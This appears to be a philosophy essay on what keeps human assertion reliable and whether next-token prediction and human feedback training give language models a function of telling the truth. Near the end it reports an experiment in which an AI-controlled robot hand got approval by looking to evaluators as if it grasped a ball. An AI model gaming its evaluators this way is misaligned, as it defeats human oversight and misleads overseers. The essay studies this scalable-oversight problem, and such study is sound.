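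Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that they are honest because lying is hard work. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent, hold back the truth that comes to mind first, and watch the listener for signs of doubt. Most people also feel bad about lying. Sperber (2013) replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* that speakers' honesty itself results largely from hearers' vigilance.

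The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the 54% applies to lies that people try to detect as they hear them. Michaelian accepts that people often find out later, from physical evidence or from somebody else, but he doesn't count this as vigilance. The walker may not notice that a villager is lying to him, but he will know when he reaches the hut. It makes little difference to the speaker whether hearers detect a lie at once or the next morning, provided they remember who told it.

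It is still disputed whether speakers would stay honest if hearers became careless. If honesty depends mostly on the effort and discomfort of lying, speakers should stay fairly honest even with gullible hearers. If it depends on the risk of getting caught, they should become less honest as hearers check less. This matters for any new kind of speaker that can produce falsehoods as easily as truths, because only hearers' checking would then keep it honest, and it isn't clear how much people check what chatbots tell them.

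### Reputation

Vigilance protects a hearer from a particular falsehood, and reputation gives the speaker a reason not to tell another. In Graham's example, Annie lies to Barney, who finds out and doesn't believe her the next day. Christine may have seen this happen, and she may tell Dora. Annie then has trouble influencing any of them and learns that she is better off telling the truth.

Suppose a lie would gain Annie 5 points today, and being believed would gain her 1 point in each of the twenty more conversations she expects to have with these people. If there is an even chance that they will catch her and never believe her again, she loses 10 future points on average by lying, so the lie isn't worth telling. If she is leaving town tomorrow, she loses nothing. This is why telephone swindlers call strangers, and why people are wary of what a salesman says on the last day of a fair.

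Reputation keeps speakers truthful only if hearers discover the falsehood, remember who told it, and can ask someone else. Michaelian notes that people are poor at remembering where they heard something. Sperber points out that hearers sometimes have to rely on a known liar because nobody else has the information, and that they may value a speaker's loyalty more than his accuracy.

### Social norms and punishment

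Graham adds a final explanation, which is that people punish those who mislead them. In many parts of the United States, people hold doors open for strangers behind them, and they give a dirty look to anyone who lets the door swing shut or doesn't say thank you. In South Korea, according to Graham, people let doors close behind them and nobody minds. A social norm exists when enough people in a group think that one ought to act in a certain way, know that others think so too, and disapprove of anyone who doesn't act that way. People then conform because they would feel ashamed not to, or because they fear what others will think.

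Norms can solve the stability problem because disapproval makes lying less worthwhile. Suppose two fishermen can each tell the other where the fish are or send him to the wrong place. If both are honest, each catches 3 fish. If both mislead each other, each catches 1. If only one is honest, he catches nothing and the other catches 5. Each does better by misleading, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. But if the village despises anyone who misleads a neighbour, and being despised is as bad as losing 3 fish, then misleading an honest man is worth 2 instead of 5, and misleading a dishonest one is worth −2 instead of 1. Being honest is still worth 3 if the other man is honest and 0 if he isn't, so both men now do better by being honest.

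Graham thinks telling the truth is a clear example of such a norm. We praise honest people, feel betrayed by liars, and are embarrassed when we give a tourist wrong directions. Roughly, he says the norm requires us to give people information they need if we have it, and not to give them false or misleading information.

A norm can keep a practice accurate without requiring the truth on every occasion. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham 2023) argues for this partly by discussing the philosopher John Turri's experiments about a woman called Maria, who keeps a careful inventory of her watches. A guest asks whether she owns a certain Rolex, and the inventory says that she does. Turri told some participants that the inventory was right and others that it was wrong. Only 3% of the first group said that Maria shouldn't tell her guest she owns the watch, compared with over 80% of the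 second. People therefore seem to require assertions to be true, however good the speaker's reasons.

Marsili and Wiegmann repeated the experiment with an inaccurate inventory, and 180 of their 202 participants said Maria shouldn't say it. They then asked half of these people to choose between two explanations. Sixty-four percent said she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, even if she wouldn't violate a rule, and 35% said she would also violate a rule. Graham concludes that most participants took "should" to be about achieving her aim and not about what is permissible. In his view, we don't blame people for false assertions that they had good reason to believe.

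A third of those participants thought Maria would break a rule, so people may not all have the same norm. But Graham's weaker norm would be enough to sustain the function. If people assert only what they have good reason to believe, most of what they assert will be true, and an occasional well-supported but false assertion like Maria's won't bring the practice below its threshold.

### Handicaps and deterrents

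The philosopher Mitchell Green had also argued that penalties keep assertion honest, but he compared assertions to peacocks' tails. According to the biological theory he drew on, a big tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health. Biologists call such a signal a handicap. As Bruner (2024) explains in *Assertions*, Green argued that speakers put their credibility at risk when they assert something, and that this risk makes an assertion strong evidence that the speaker believes it.

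*Self-expression, expressiveness, and sincerity* (2010) objects to Green's claim that a speaker who takes on this liability shows what is in their mind. It argues that the liability only gives us reason to think that the speaker is in a certain state of mind, and such evidence can mislead. The car seller also risks his credibility when he vouches for the gearbox, but he can't be showing us a belief he doesn't have.

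Graham objected in a later article that assertions aren't handicaps. As Bruner reports the argument, healthy peacocks are burdened by their tails, but honest speakers lose no credibility by speaking. A handicap also reliably signals only the quality it wastes. A man can prove he has money by wasting 80,000 dollars on a huge pickup truck to fetch his groceries, but a speaker can't prove credibility that way. Graham therefore classed the penalties for false assertion as deterrents, meaning losses that a dishonest signaller is likely to suffer if caught. A deterrent works only if hearers can check the signal and punish a dishonest sender, and if the punishment outweighs what the sender gains by deceiving.

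Bruner agrees that Green's mechanism is really a deterrent, but doubts that deterrents make assertions strong evidence of belief. To show why, he models a conversation between two friends. Alf wants to open a bakery, and Betty has inherited some money. She will invest if she believes Alf thinks the market is good. Alf always knows whether it's good, and he wants the money either way. When the market is bad, he can admit it or lie. Betty can take his word or investigate. Investigating always reveals a lie, and she punishes him if she finds one.

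The model has four quantities:

- q is the probability that the market is good.
- m is what it costs Betty to investigate.
- c is what it costs her to punish Alf.
- s is what the punishment costs Alf.

If Alf were always honest, Betty would be wasting her effort by investigating, so she would stop. Once she stopped, he would do better to lie. If he always lied when the market was bad, it would be worth her while to investigate again, provided the costs were low enough, and then he would do better to be honest. The only stable arrangement is one in which both act unpredictably, with Alf sometimes lying and Betty sometimes checking. The rates are:

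- Alf lies in a bad market with probability m / [(1 − q)(1 − c)].
- Betty investigates with probability 1 / (1 + s).

The size of the punishment, s, affects only how often Betty investigates. If s rises from 1 to 9, she investigates a tenth of the time instead of half, and Alf lies as often as before. A harsher punishment makes each check deter Alf more, so Betty needs fewer checks to keep him from lying more often. But if he lied any less, checking would no longer be worthwhile for her, so she would stop, and he would soon lie more again.

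With Bruner's figures of m = 0.2, c = 0.4 and an even chance of a good market, Alf lies in two-thirds of bad markets. His saying that the market is good raises the probability that he believes it from 50% to only 60%. If the market is good 66% of the time, his saying so raises the probability from 66% to 66.44%, which is hardly evidence. A hearer like the walker, who needs 80%, would ignore him in both cases.

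The same formulas suggest that making claims easier to check increases honesty more than punishing lies severely. If investigating lowers Betty's payoff by 0.02 instead of 0.2, and good and bad markets are again equally likely, Alf lies in about 7% of bad markets, and his saying that the market is good raises the probability that it is from 50% to about 94%. This fits Michaelian's point about finding out later, since a walker who spends a cold night on the mountain learns whether a villager told the truth without making any effort to check.

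Bruner thinks that guilt, unlike outside punishment, can keep a speaker honest even when nobody checks. Alf feels guilty about a lie whether or not Betty investigates. If the guilt outweighs what he would gain, he never lies, and Betty can take his word. Bruner calls this a handicap-like mechanism, because the penalty for a false signal doesn't depend on what the receiver does. Milder guilt may still leave assertions partly informative. But the mechanism requires a speaker who can suffer from having lied, and a language model may not be able to.

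Bruner's model is a weaker objection to Graham's wider theory than to an account based on deterrents alone. In the model, Betty calculates whether punishing Alf is worthwhile, while Graham holds that disapproval, guilt and shame are mostly automatic. Graham's norms also include the guilt that Bruner recommends. But even automatic disapproval requires somebody to discover the lie, so Bruner's result about checking still holds. Bruner's calculations cover only sincerity, because Alf is never wrong about the market. He suspects that the results would be similar for speakers who assert things without good evidence, but he doesn't work this out.

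### When reliability falls

If none of these mechanisms keeps speakers accurate enough, Graham expects the signal to lose its function, change its function or disappear. This can happen slowly. The boy who cried wolf fooled the villagers more than once before they stopped coming, and if listening makes hearers only slightly worse off, they may take years to notice the harm.

Sperber and colleagues describe experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys stopped acting on the alarm calls of an individual that had given a series of false alarms. They suggest that the other monkeys may simply have treated its calls as noise. Alarm calls in general kept their function because the other callers were still reliable. Assertions probably keep their function through most failures in human speech too, because people stop believing one person, or one kind of claim, long before they stop believing assertions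 altogether.

A signal can also survive by becoming useful for something else. Few callers believe the recorded message that their call is important, but hearing it lets them know they're still connected, which may be why some of them stay on the line.

Other signals fall out of use, even among honest senders. If enough swindlers call people and claim to be from the bank, people will start hanging up on anyone who says so. The swindlers will then have no reason to keep trying, and a bank that really has noticed a fraud will need another way to tell its customers.

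## Does predicting human text pass the function on?

Hearers help keep human speakers accurate by finding out who misled them, remembering it and telling others. None of this happens to a language model while it learns to predict text. Nobody believes or disbelieves it, it has no reputation to lose, and its training data contains only the written results of a practice that other speakers kept going. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod nevertheless argues, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), that next-token training can make a model's sentences part of the same history as our own. He asks whether the sentences mean anything, but his answer depends on their function.

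### Function by descent

If Millikan is right about the indicative mood, each new indicative sentence inherits the function of informing from earlier ones, whatever the speaker has in mind. A receptionist may be thinking about her lunch when she tells a caller that the office shuts at five, but her sentence still has the function of informing the caller.

This lets Grindrod leave open whether a model believes or intends anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models seem to lack the intention to communicate, but on Millikan's view a sentence can have its function without that intention.

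But a mark doesn't inherit the functions of words just by looking like them. In an example that goes back to Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across a beach happens to leave a track in the shape of English words, such as "Nero played while Rome burned". The track would have had the same shape if nobody had ever spoken English. Grindrod concludes that the words' functions don't help explain the track, so the track doesn't inherit them. Those functions do help explain what the receptionist says, because she learned the indicative from people who used it to tell each other things.

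Grindrod thinks that a language model is more like the receptionist than the ant. The model is trained on text in which people use words for particular purposes, and it predicts that text better if it picks up whatever governs those uses. Whether a writer puts "safe" or "dangerous" after the name of a drug depends partly on what the two words are for. A model sensitive to this will tend to put each word where a person would, so the word's past usefulness helps explain why the model produces it.

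Some evidence suggests that models pick up more than which words appear next to each other. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which we can think of as a position in space. Grindrod cites a 2013 finding by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues that the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen". Nobody had labelled these words as masculine or feminine. Other researchers later recovered parts of speech and grammatical roles from the internal states of BERT, an early language model, although its training text didn't mark them either.

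Grindrod contrasts such models with a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. A bigram model might write "the drug is safe to the river is open", since every pair of neighbouring words is common enough. Grindrod thinks the model's analysis of English is too shallow for the functions of words to explain its output, even though that output also derives from English text and would have been different if people had written differently. The model captures the fact that "safe" often follows "is", but hardly anything about why people call things safe.

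*LLMs and meaning (again)*, a blog post replying to Grindrod, argues that this contrast assumes what he needs to show. Both programs estimate probabilities from word frequencies. The larger one also uses hidden variables, but plausible output doesn't prove that these variables stand for meanings, and the post expresses doubt that they do.

The objection is fair about plausible output. The findings about embeddings and BERT are better evidence, because they concern what is inside the model, but they don't settle at what point a word's function begins to explain why the word appears. A program that looks at the previous two words is a little less shallow than a bigram model, and one that looks at the previous ten is less shallow still. Grindrod himself says that the function plays its part in a very unhuman way, through a massive analysis of past usage.

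### The sentence and the disposition behind it

Even if Grindrod is right about the sentence, the model's disposition to produce it may have a different function. A photocopy of a bus timetable has the function of telling passengers when the buses leave, as the original does, but the photocopier doesn't have that function. It would copy a page of scribble just as well, and it would keep copying the timetable after the bus times had changed.

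Unlike a photocopier, a model writes many new sentences. For example, it might write that a particular new painkiller is safe with alcohol when nobody has written that before. Although the words and grammar have long histories of informing people, this combination of them has no history. If the sentence is true, that is partly because of how the model combines words. So we have to include the model's disposition when we explain the sentence's accuracy, whereas we can explain a photocopy's accuracy by the accuracy of the original.

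After discussing Millikan, Grindrod turns to the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. A town's residents are producers for its name, because they deal with the town itself and can add to what people know about it. Someone who has only read about the town is a consumer. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use.

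Consumers can use a word well, but they depend on producers to notice when the facts change. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes the related point, about Grindrod's use of Millikan, that a form of words can keep its stabilising function while training preserves only the effects of whatever once kept speakers accurate. Reynolds imagines two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." In a laboratory, a calibrated instrument produces the figure, and test standards and later checks can expose an error. A model working from text alone produces the same sentence because figures like this are common in such reports.

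The two sentences have the same meaning and, if Grindrod is right, the same inherited function. But if the sample had contained 5 mg, the laboratory would have reported 5 mg, while the model would have written the same sentence as before. Reynolds says that the model's output can have derivative answerability, which means that corrections made by earlier writers still influence it. It lacks live answerability, because a new discrepancy cannot affect it after training ends. This applies to a model on its own, since one that can search the web or run a test has other ways to get new information.

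Another, simpler obstacle is that a proper function requires a history of effects, and a model produces no answers during next-token training. It only assigns probabilities to words that people have already written. When this training ends, the model's disposition to answer questions hasn't yet informed anybody, so it hasn't acquired the function of informing through its own effects.

A defender of inheritance might trace the history further back. People kept making assertions because assertions informed others, and this is why there was so much text for the model to learn from. Perhaps the model's disposition descends from ours, as a child's way of talking descends from her parents'. The child's disposition would then have the function of informing before she had told anyone anything.

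A child learning to talk does more than copy sentences. She sees her father look out of the window before he says that it's raining, and she gets into trouble if she says she has fed the cat when she hasn't. Text records what writers said, but much less often how they found out or what happened to them when they were wrong. Whether a model ends up disposed to say what is true, or only what people tend to say, depends on what its training rewards.

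### What the loss rewards

For a text made up of tokens x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ, the average next-token loss is:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + ... + log p(xₙ | x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁)]

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token given the first, and so on through the text. The formula has no term for whether the text is true.

Suppose that 70% of the texts that ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis answer "yes", which is false, and 30% answer "no". If the model gives "yes" the probability q, its average loss on that word is:

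−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 3.23, and further training would push it towards the false answer. A model that gave the false answer a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the mixture of answers rather than to favour the truth or the most popular opinion. If a chatbot then always displays the most probable answer, it will answer "yes" every time.

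Dalla Riva (2026) proves this result in general in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. When a model treats a group of cases alike, its best prediction for them is the average of what is written in the texts across that group.

The mix of true and false claims depends on how a text begins. Perhaps only 2% of texts that open like a rheumatology textbook say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, while perhaps 95% of forwarded emails about grandmothers' remedies do. The best predictor matches both rates. It therefore has the information needed to give the correct answer when continuing such an email, but training it to predict text doesn't reward doing so, because the email's writer probably wouldn't give that answer.

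Grindrod doesn't think that next-token training gives a model's internal states the function of representing the world. He asks us to imagine an artificial language that nobody has ever interpreted. It has a vocabulary and elaborate rules about which symbols can follow which, but its symbols stand for nothing. A model could learn to predict texts in this language and write convincing new ones, and its loss would fall just as it does with English. Yet none of its output could be true or false, let alone inform anyone.

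The example shows that success at next-token prediction doesn't by itself give a model the function of informing. It shows less about models that learn from English, because a thing's function depends on its actual history. A girl might learn a nonsense rhyme and her home address by the same method, repeating each until she gets it right, but her habit of reciting the address could still have something to do with where she lives. We still need to know what explains a model's success when the text it predicts is about something.

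Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, works this out for one algorithm that produces embeddings. Teleosemantic theories, including Millikan's, explain what a state represents by its function. The algorithm is Word2Vec, according to Umeå University's notice of a talk with the same title, and was introduced by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict missing words from the words around them, and keeps some of the network's weights as embeddings.

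Mallory argues that these embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe something and direct behaviour at the same time. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where food is and sends other bees to it. In Mallory's view, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears, and it is accurate if it matches them. If "knuckle" often appears near "arthritis", an accurate embedding will reflect that, whether or not knuckles actually get arthritis.

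Word2Vec is far simpler than a modern language model. It gives "bank" the same embedding in sentences about rivers and about money, so Mallory's conclusion might not carry over to larger systems. But *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a similar conclusion about those systems, arguing that the internal states of models with only next-token training represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often words appear together. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language.

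These arguments often rely on a contrast between patterns in language and patterns in the world. For example, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) says that a model learns that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital", and that this is a pattern in how people talk about the world. That's true, but people talk this way largely because Paris is the capital of France. Patterns in language can therefore carry information about patterns in the world, and a model that captures them may also capture a good deal of that information.

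### Why good prediction often requires facts

The knuckle example makes prediction seem less likely to produce true answers than it usually is, because it involves a mistake that most writers share. But writers often make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of texts about a minor battle give the right year, and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong years. The best predictor gives the right year a probability of 40% and each wrong year 6%. If it always displays the most probable answer, it will give the right year every time, even though most of the texts it learned from were wrong.

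Much of what people write is more accurate than this. Encyclopedias, textbooks and scientific papers are mostly right about ordinary matters of fact, so a model that keeps getting the boiling point of water wrong will have a higher loss on them. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, treats truth-telling as one of several patterns in text that a model can learn. Grammar excludes ill-formed sentences, and shared concepts exclude sentences like "the flower smells purple". Truth-telling excludes sentences that make sense but are false, like "the leaves of trees are most often orange". Writers mostly keep to this pattern, so a model can learn it as it learns grammar, although Broersen denies that chatbots then base what they say on what they know.

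Facts also help a model predict text that doesn't state them. The position of Lyon influences what people write about train times, weather, wine and the drive to Marseille. A model that had learned where Lyon is could predict all of these a little better than one that had memorised each separately. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes this as the imprint that the world leaves on language, and reviews several experiments that tested for it inside models.

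In one of these, Liétard and colleagues (2021) used several models' internal representations to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. Predictions from every model were better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In another, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models a few colour names with their RGB values (the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour), then asked for the values of other colours. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only on text, did well.

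Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such matches prove much by themselves, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. For a state to represent Lyon's position, training must also have kept it because it carried information about where Lyon is. They doubt that next-token training meets this condition, since its immediate goal concerns only text, and they rely mainly on later fine-tuning aimed at accuracy.

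In a 2026 summary of their argument, however, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction may sometimes be enough. Their best case is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game from written lists of moves. The model never sees a board, but it will predict better if it keeps track of the pieces, because whether a move is legal depends on where they are. Researchers have found that such models have internal states that encode the positions of the pieces and influence the moves the models produce. Training seems to have kept these states because they track something outside the text.

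The example is clear because the game has strict rules and players follow them. If the lists were full of illegal moves, keeping track of the pieces would help less. Writing about drugs and knuckles is less orderly than a list of moves, so we need to know when tracking the facts behind a text helps a model predict it.

### When tracking the world lowers the loss

Dalla Riva gives an exact answer for an idealised case in which the world can be in various states and the state affects what people write. If a model treats two states alike although the texts written in them differ, its loss increases by an amount that depends on how much the texts differ. If the texts don't differ, treating the states alike adds no loss. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss if and only if it distinguishes every pair of states for which the training text differs.

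In a made-up case, one drug is safe with alcohol, another is dangerous, and the relevant texts are split evenly between them. Writers call the safe drug safe 90% of the time and the dangerous drug safe 20% of the time. A model that distinguishes the drugs can match both figures, and its average loss on the word "safe" or "dangerous" is about 0.41. A model that treats them alike can do no better than give "safe" a probability of 55% for both, and its average loss is about 0.69. Learning which drug is which therefore reduces the model's average loss by about 0.28.

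Dalla Riva tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. The texts were *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto* in several languages, and the "state of the world" was the language or group of languages. Exact calculations on passages from *Alice* and the *Manifesto* gave the extra loss the formula predicts. As Dalla Riva included more contexts, the number of groups distinguishable from the text rose from one to five.

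These experiments support the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about facts such as drug safety, which, unlike the language of a passage, are not visible in almost every word. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will find the best possible predictor it describes.

The theory also predicts where models will go wrong. When training favours simpler solutions, the first distinctions to disappear are those that reduce loss very little. If the two drugs come up in only one word out of ten million, telling them apart lowers the average loss by 0.000000028. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), connect some of the falsehoods that chatbots make up with facts that appear only rarely in training text. Dalla Riva suggests that whether a proof is valid, or a program correct, may also make little difference to which word comes next.

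A model can also do as well as possible on its training text and still fail in use when someone asks about a difference that never appeared in that text. If the model's fixed weights treat the two cases alike, rewording the question will not help. For example, a model whose training text described two drugs as equally safe would fail in this way if a trial had just shown that one was less safe than the other.

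### Is truth selected, or does it come along?

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difference with a toy. It is a tube containing balls of several sizes and shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy reliably picks out green balls. But it picks them out for their size, and a small red ball would fall through just as easily.

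Next-token training seems to select true answers for their fit with the text rather than for their truth, just as the balls were not selected for their colour. When the text and the facts differ, the loss favours the text. If every encyclopedia gave the wrong height for a mountain, the loss would favour the wrong height. If the mountain lost ten metres in an earthquake and nobody rewrote the encyclopedias, the loss would still favour the old height.

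One might object that this reasoning proves too much. Graham counts both beating and pumping as functions of the heart, although beating is only a means to pumping. So if a model predicts text by keeping track of the facts, keeping track of them may also be one of its functions.

This seems right about the model's internal states, at least in cases like the board game. Tracking the pieces helps the model predict moves, and training keeps the state that tracks them. But a model can track a fact without stating it. Suppose we trained a model on the letters of Coady's Martians, who always say something false about what is out of sight. The letters would contain information about the river, because the Martians write that it has flooded only when it hasn't. The best predictor would distinguish a flooded river from an unflooded one, as Dalla Riva's theorem requires, and would then make the false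 report every time.

The drug example can show the same thing without the Martians. If writers call the dangerous drug safe 70% of the time and the safe drug safe 90% of the time, telling the drugs apart still lowers the model's loss, though now only by about 0.03. The best predictor distinguishes the drugs and still gives a 70% probability to calling the dangerous one safe. Training can select for tracking the world because it helps predict text, but telling the truth lowers the loss only where writers told the truth.

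A base model's accuracy therefore looks like a side effect of the accuracy of the people who wrote its training text, though often a dependable one. Someone could learn many true things from such a model even if informing isn't the function of its disposition to answer, just as a doctor can rely on heart sounds even though the heart's function isn't to make them. Whether informing is the function would matter where people are commonly wrong, because there a better predictor of human text should be less truthful.

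In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested language models on *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models, which predict text better, were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same kind, but they did better on similar trivia questions without a popular wrong answer. The researchers called the errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that training makes likely because people often write them.

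The 58% is a poor measure of GPT-3's general accuracy, since the researchers had removed many questions that it answered correctly. The opposite effects of model size on the two sets of questions are more informative, because we would expect them if training selected for fit with the text and made answers true only where the text was true.

Lin, Hilton and Evans's results don't describe today's leading chatbots, which answer most questions of this kind correctly and often explain the misconception as well. We can't credit all of this improvement to next-token training, because these chatbots have been through several further stages of training, and the questions and their correct answers have been on the web since 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) offers a partial comparison. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and the large improvement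 came after human feedback training.

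## Does human feedback select for truth or for approval?

GPT-4 improved greatly on TruthfulQA after OpenAI trained it on people's choices between its answers. These people may have preferred true answers, and training may have made such answers more common because they were true. Or they may have preferred answers that they already believed or simply liked, and on most of the questions those answers were also true. The score would go up in either case, but the model's disposition to answer would have a different function in each, and the model would give different answers to questions that these people got wrong.

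### How preferences change a model

Call the people who compare answers raters, and the reward model's score for an answer its reward. Developers usually connect rewards with raters' choices between two answers, A and B, by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The formula is easier to read the other way round, with the difference in reward equal to the logarithm of the odds:

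r(A) − r(B) = log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]

If raters prefer answer A to answer B in 75 comparisons out of 100, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's reward should be higher than B's by log 3 (about 1.10). If they split evenly, the rewards should be equal. For each comparison, the loss is −log P(the preferred answer beats the other), and the training program adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce it.

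The predicted choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer would not change them. This means no level of reward corresponds to being true, and if both answers to a question are false, the one raters prefer still gets the higher reward.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards while staying close to its starting point. For an answer y, the quantity to maximise, on average, is:

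r(y) − β × log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave to the answer before this training, π(y) is the probability it gives now, and β determines how much it loses by moving away from where it started. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to get high rewards. At the maximum, the odds between any two answers are:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × e^([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

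Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, aims at the same odds.

When β is small, a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model's answers. Suppose the model is at first equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. If β is 1, the fully trained model gives A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. Next-token training pushes a model to reproduce the mixture of answers that people write, whereas human feedback training can make a model almost always give the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer. Real training may stop before it reaches these odds, but it pushes in that direction.

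None of these formulas mentions truth. Truth can affect the result only by affecting which answers raters prefer.

### The case for truth

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback often selects for truth. They describe how developers choose the questions, including factual ones with only one true answer, and tell people to rank the answers by explicit norms such as truthfulness. In their simplest example, the judges rank answers only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training on these rankings makes true answers more likely and strengthens whatever internal states help produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that those states have the function of tracking the facts, and that the model has the function of producing factually correct statements. It performs this function by predicting tokens, much as a heart pumps blood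 by beating.

A model can have this function and still make many mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare it with prey animals that often react to predators that aren't there, because running away needlessly is much less harmful than being eaten. But they limit their claim to subjects in which accuracy was an explicit criterion. If a developer asks raters to judge medical answers for accuracy and poems for charm, the model may have the function of stating facts when it discusses medicine but not when it writes poems.

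They suggest that other common criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, also depend on the world. A recipe is helpful only if the dish turns out well, and advice is harmless only if following it hurts nobody. This is less convincing than their argument about accuracy, since a rater who marks a recipe as helpful has probably not cooked it.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what would count as a fault in a model's internal states. Someone who isn't a head chef makes a mistake if she believes she is one, but not if she imagines it. Before fine-tuning, a model's internal states are more like imagining, because a false picture of the world could be faultless if it were simpler than the true one and predicted the training text just as well. Hofweber and colleagues argue that human feedback can reward truthfulness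 itself, so that truth becomes part of the standard for these states. They think a model could come to have beliefs this way, but the point about the standard doesn't depend on whether the states are beliefs.

Butlin and Viebahn hold that something can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning the function of fitting how things are. They think that fine-tuning for groundedness or correctness may give a model this function, but that the model still can't assert anything because nobody can sanction it. Groundedness usually means that sources support what the model says. Whether an answer meets either criterion depends on something other than how the rater feels about it. Training on human feedback doesn't necessarily select for either, since a developer could use the same method to make a model friendlier.

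Informing requires more than a descriptive function, because it requires a reader who ends up with a true belief. A device that records the temperature in a sealed cave could have the function of fitting how things are even if nobody ever read it. During human feedback training, the readers are the raters. Raters who already know the answer can recognise a true one but learn nothing from it, while raters who don't know could learn from a true answer but can't tell it from a convincing false one. Only a rater who checks, for instance by reading the drug's label, can both learn from an answer and judge it. Human feedback therefore mostly can't reward an answer for having informed its rater, but it can reward an answer for being true, and true answers may then inform other people.

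### Rewarding what raters believe

Developers give a model the designed function of telling the truth when they tell raters to prefer true answers. Whether the model also gets that proper function depends on which answers raters preferred and why. Cojocariu points out that a rater can only judge an answer against her own beliefs, and that the model gets only a number from her judgement. If she wrongly thinks a drug is safe with alcohol, an answer that agrees with her gets the same score as it would if she were right. Cojocariu concludes that human feedback selects for text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, and that this doesn't put the model in contact with it.

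In Cojocariu's main example, settlers take a model trained on Earth to Mars, where it keeps recommending that people step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu thinks its associations would begin to change only when the settlers' own writing entered its training text. But the settlers could also give such answers low ratings, and then the model would change because there is no breathable air outside. Cojocariu would no doubt insist that this change depends on the settlers' beliefs. But settlers who wrongly believed the air was breathable would soon die, and the ratings would come from those who knew better. How raters came by their beliefs therefore matters a great deal, because on many subjects raters face no consequences for being wrong.

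*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues more generally that fine-tuning redirects a model's internal states from patterns in text towards human beliefs. People express these beliefs in what they write and in how they rate answers. On this view, a tuned model represents whether people think the drug is safe, not whether it is. The paper doesn't count this against the model's competence, since it also argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world.

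As with patterns in language, the contrast between what raters believe and how the world is can be overstated, since raters often believe things because they are true. The argument is stronger where raters are commonly mistaken. If 70% of them believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and choose accordingly, the false answer gets about 0.85 more reward than the true one, even if those raters are trying to reward the truth.

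Lang and Forré (2025) formalize this problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start with an experiment in which an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle it looked like a grasp. In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator assigns a value to each feature she cares about in a system's behaviour. The behaviour's actual worth to her is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the degree to which the feature is present. Her feedback is the same sum, except that each value is multiplied by the degree to which she believes the feature is present.

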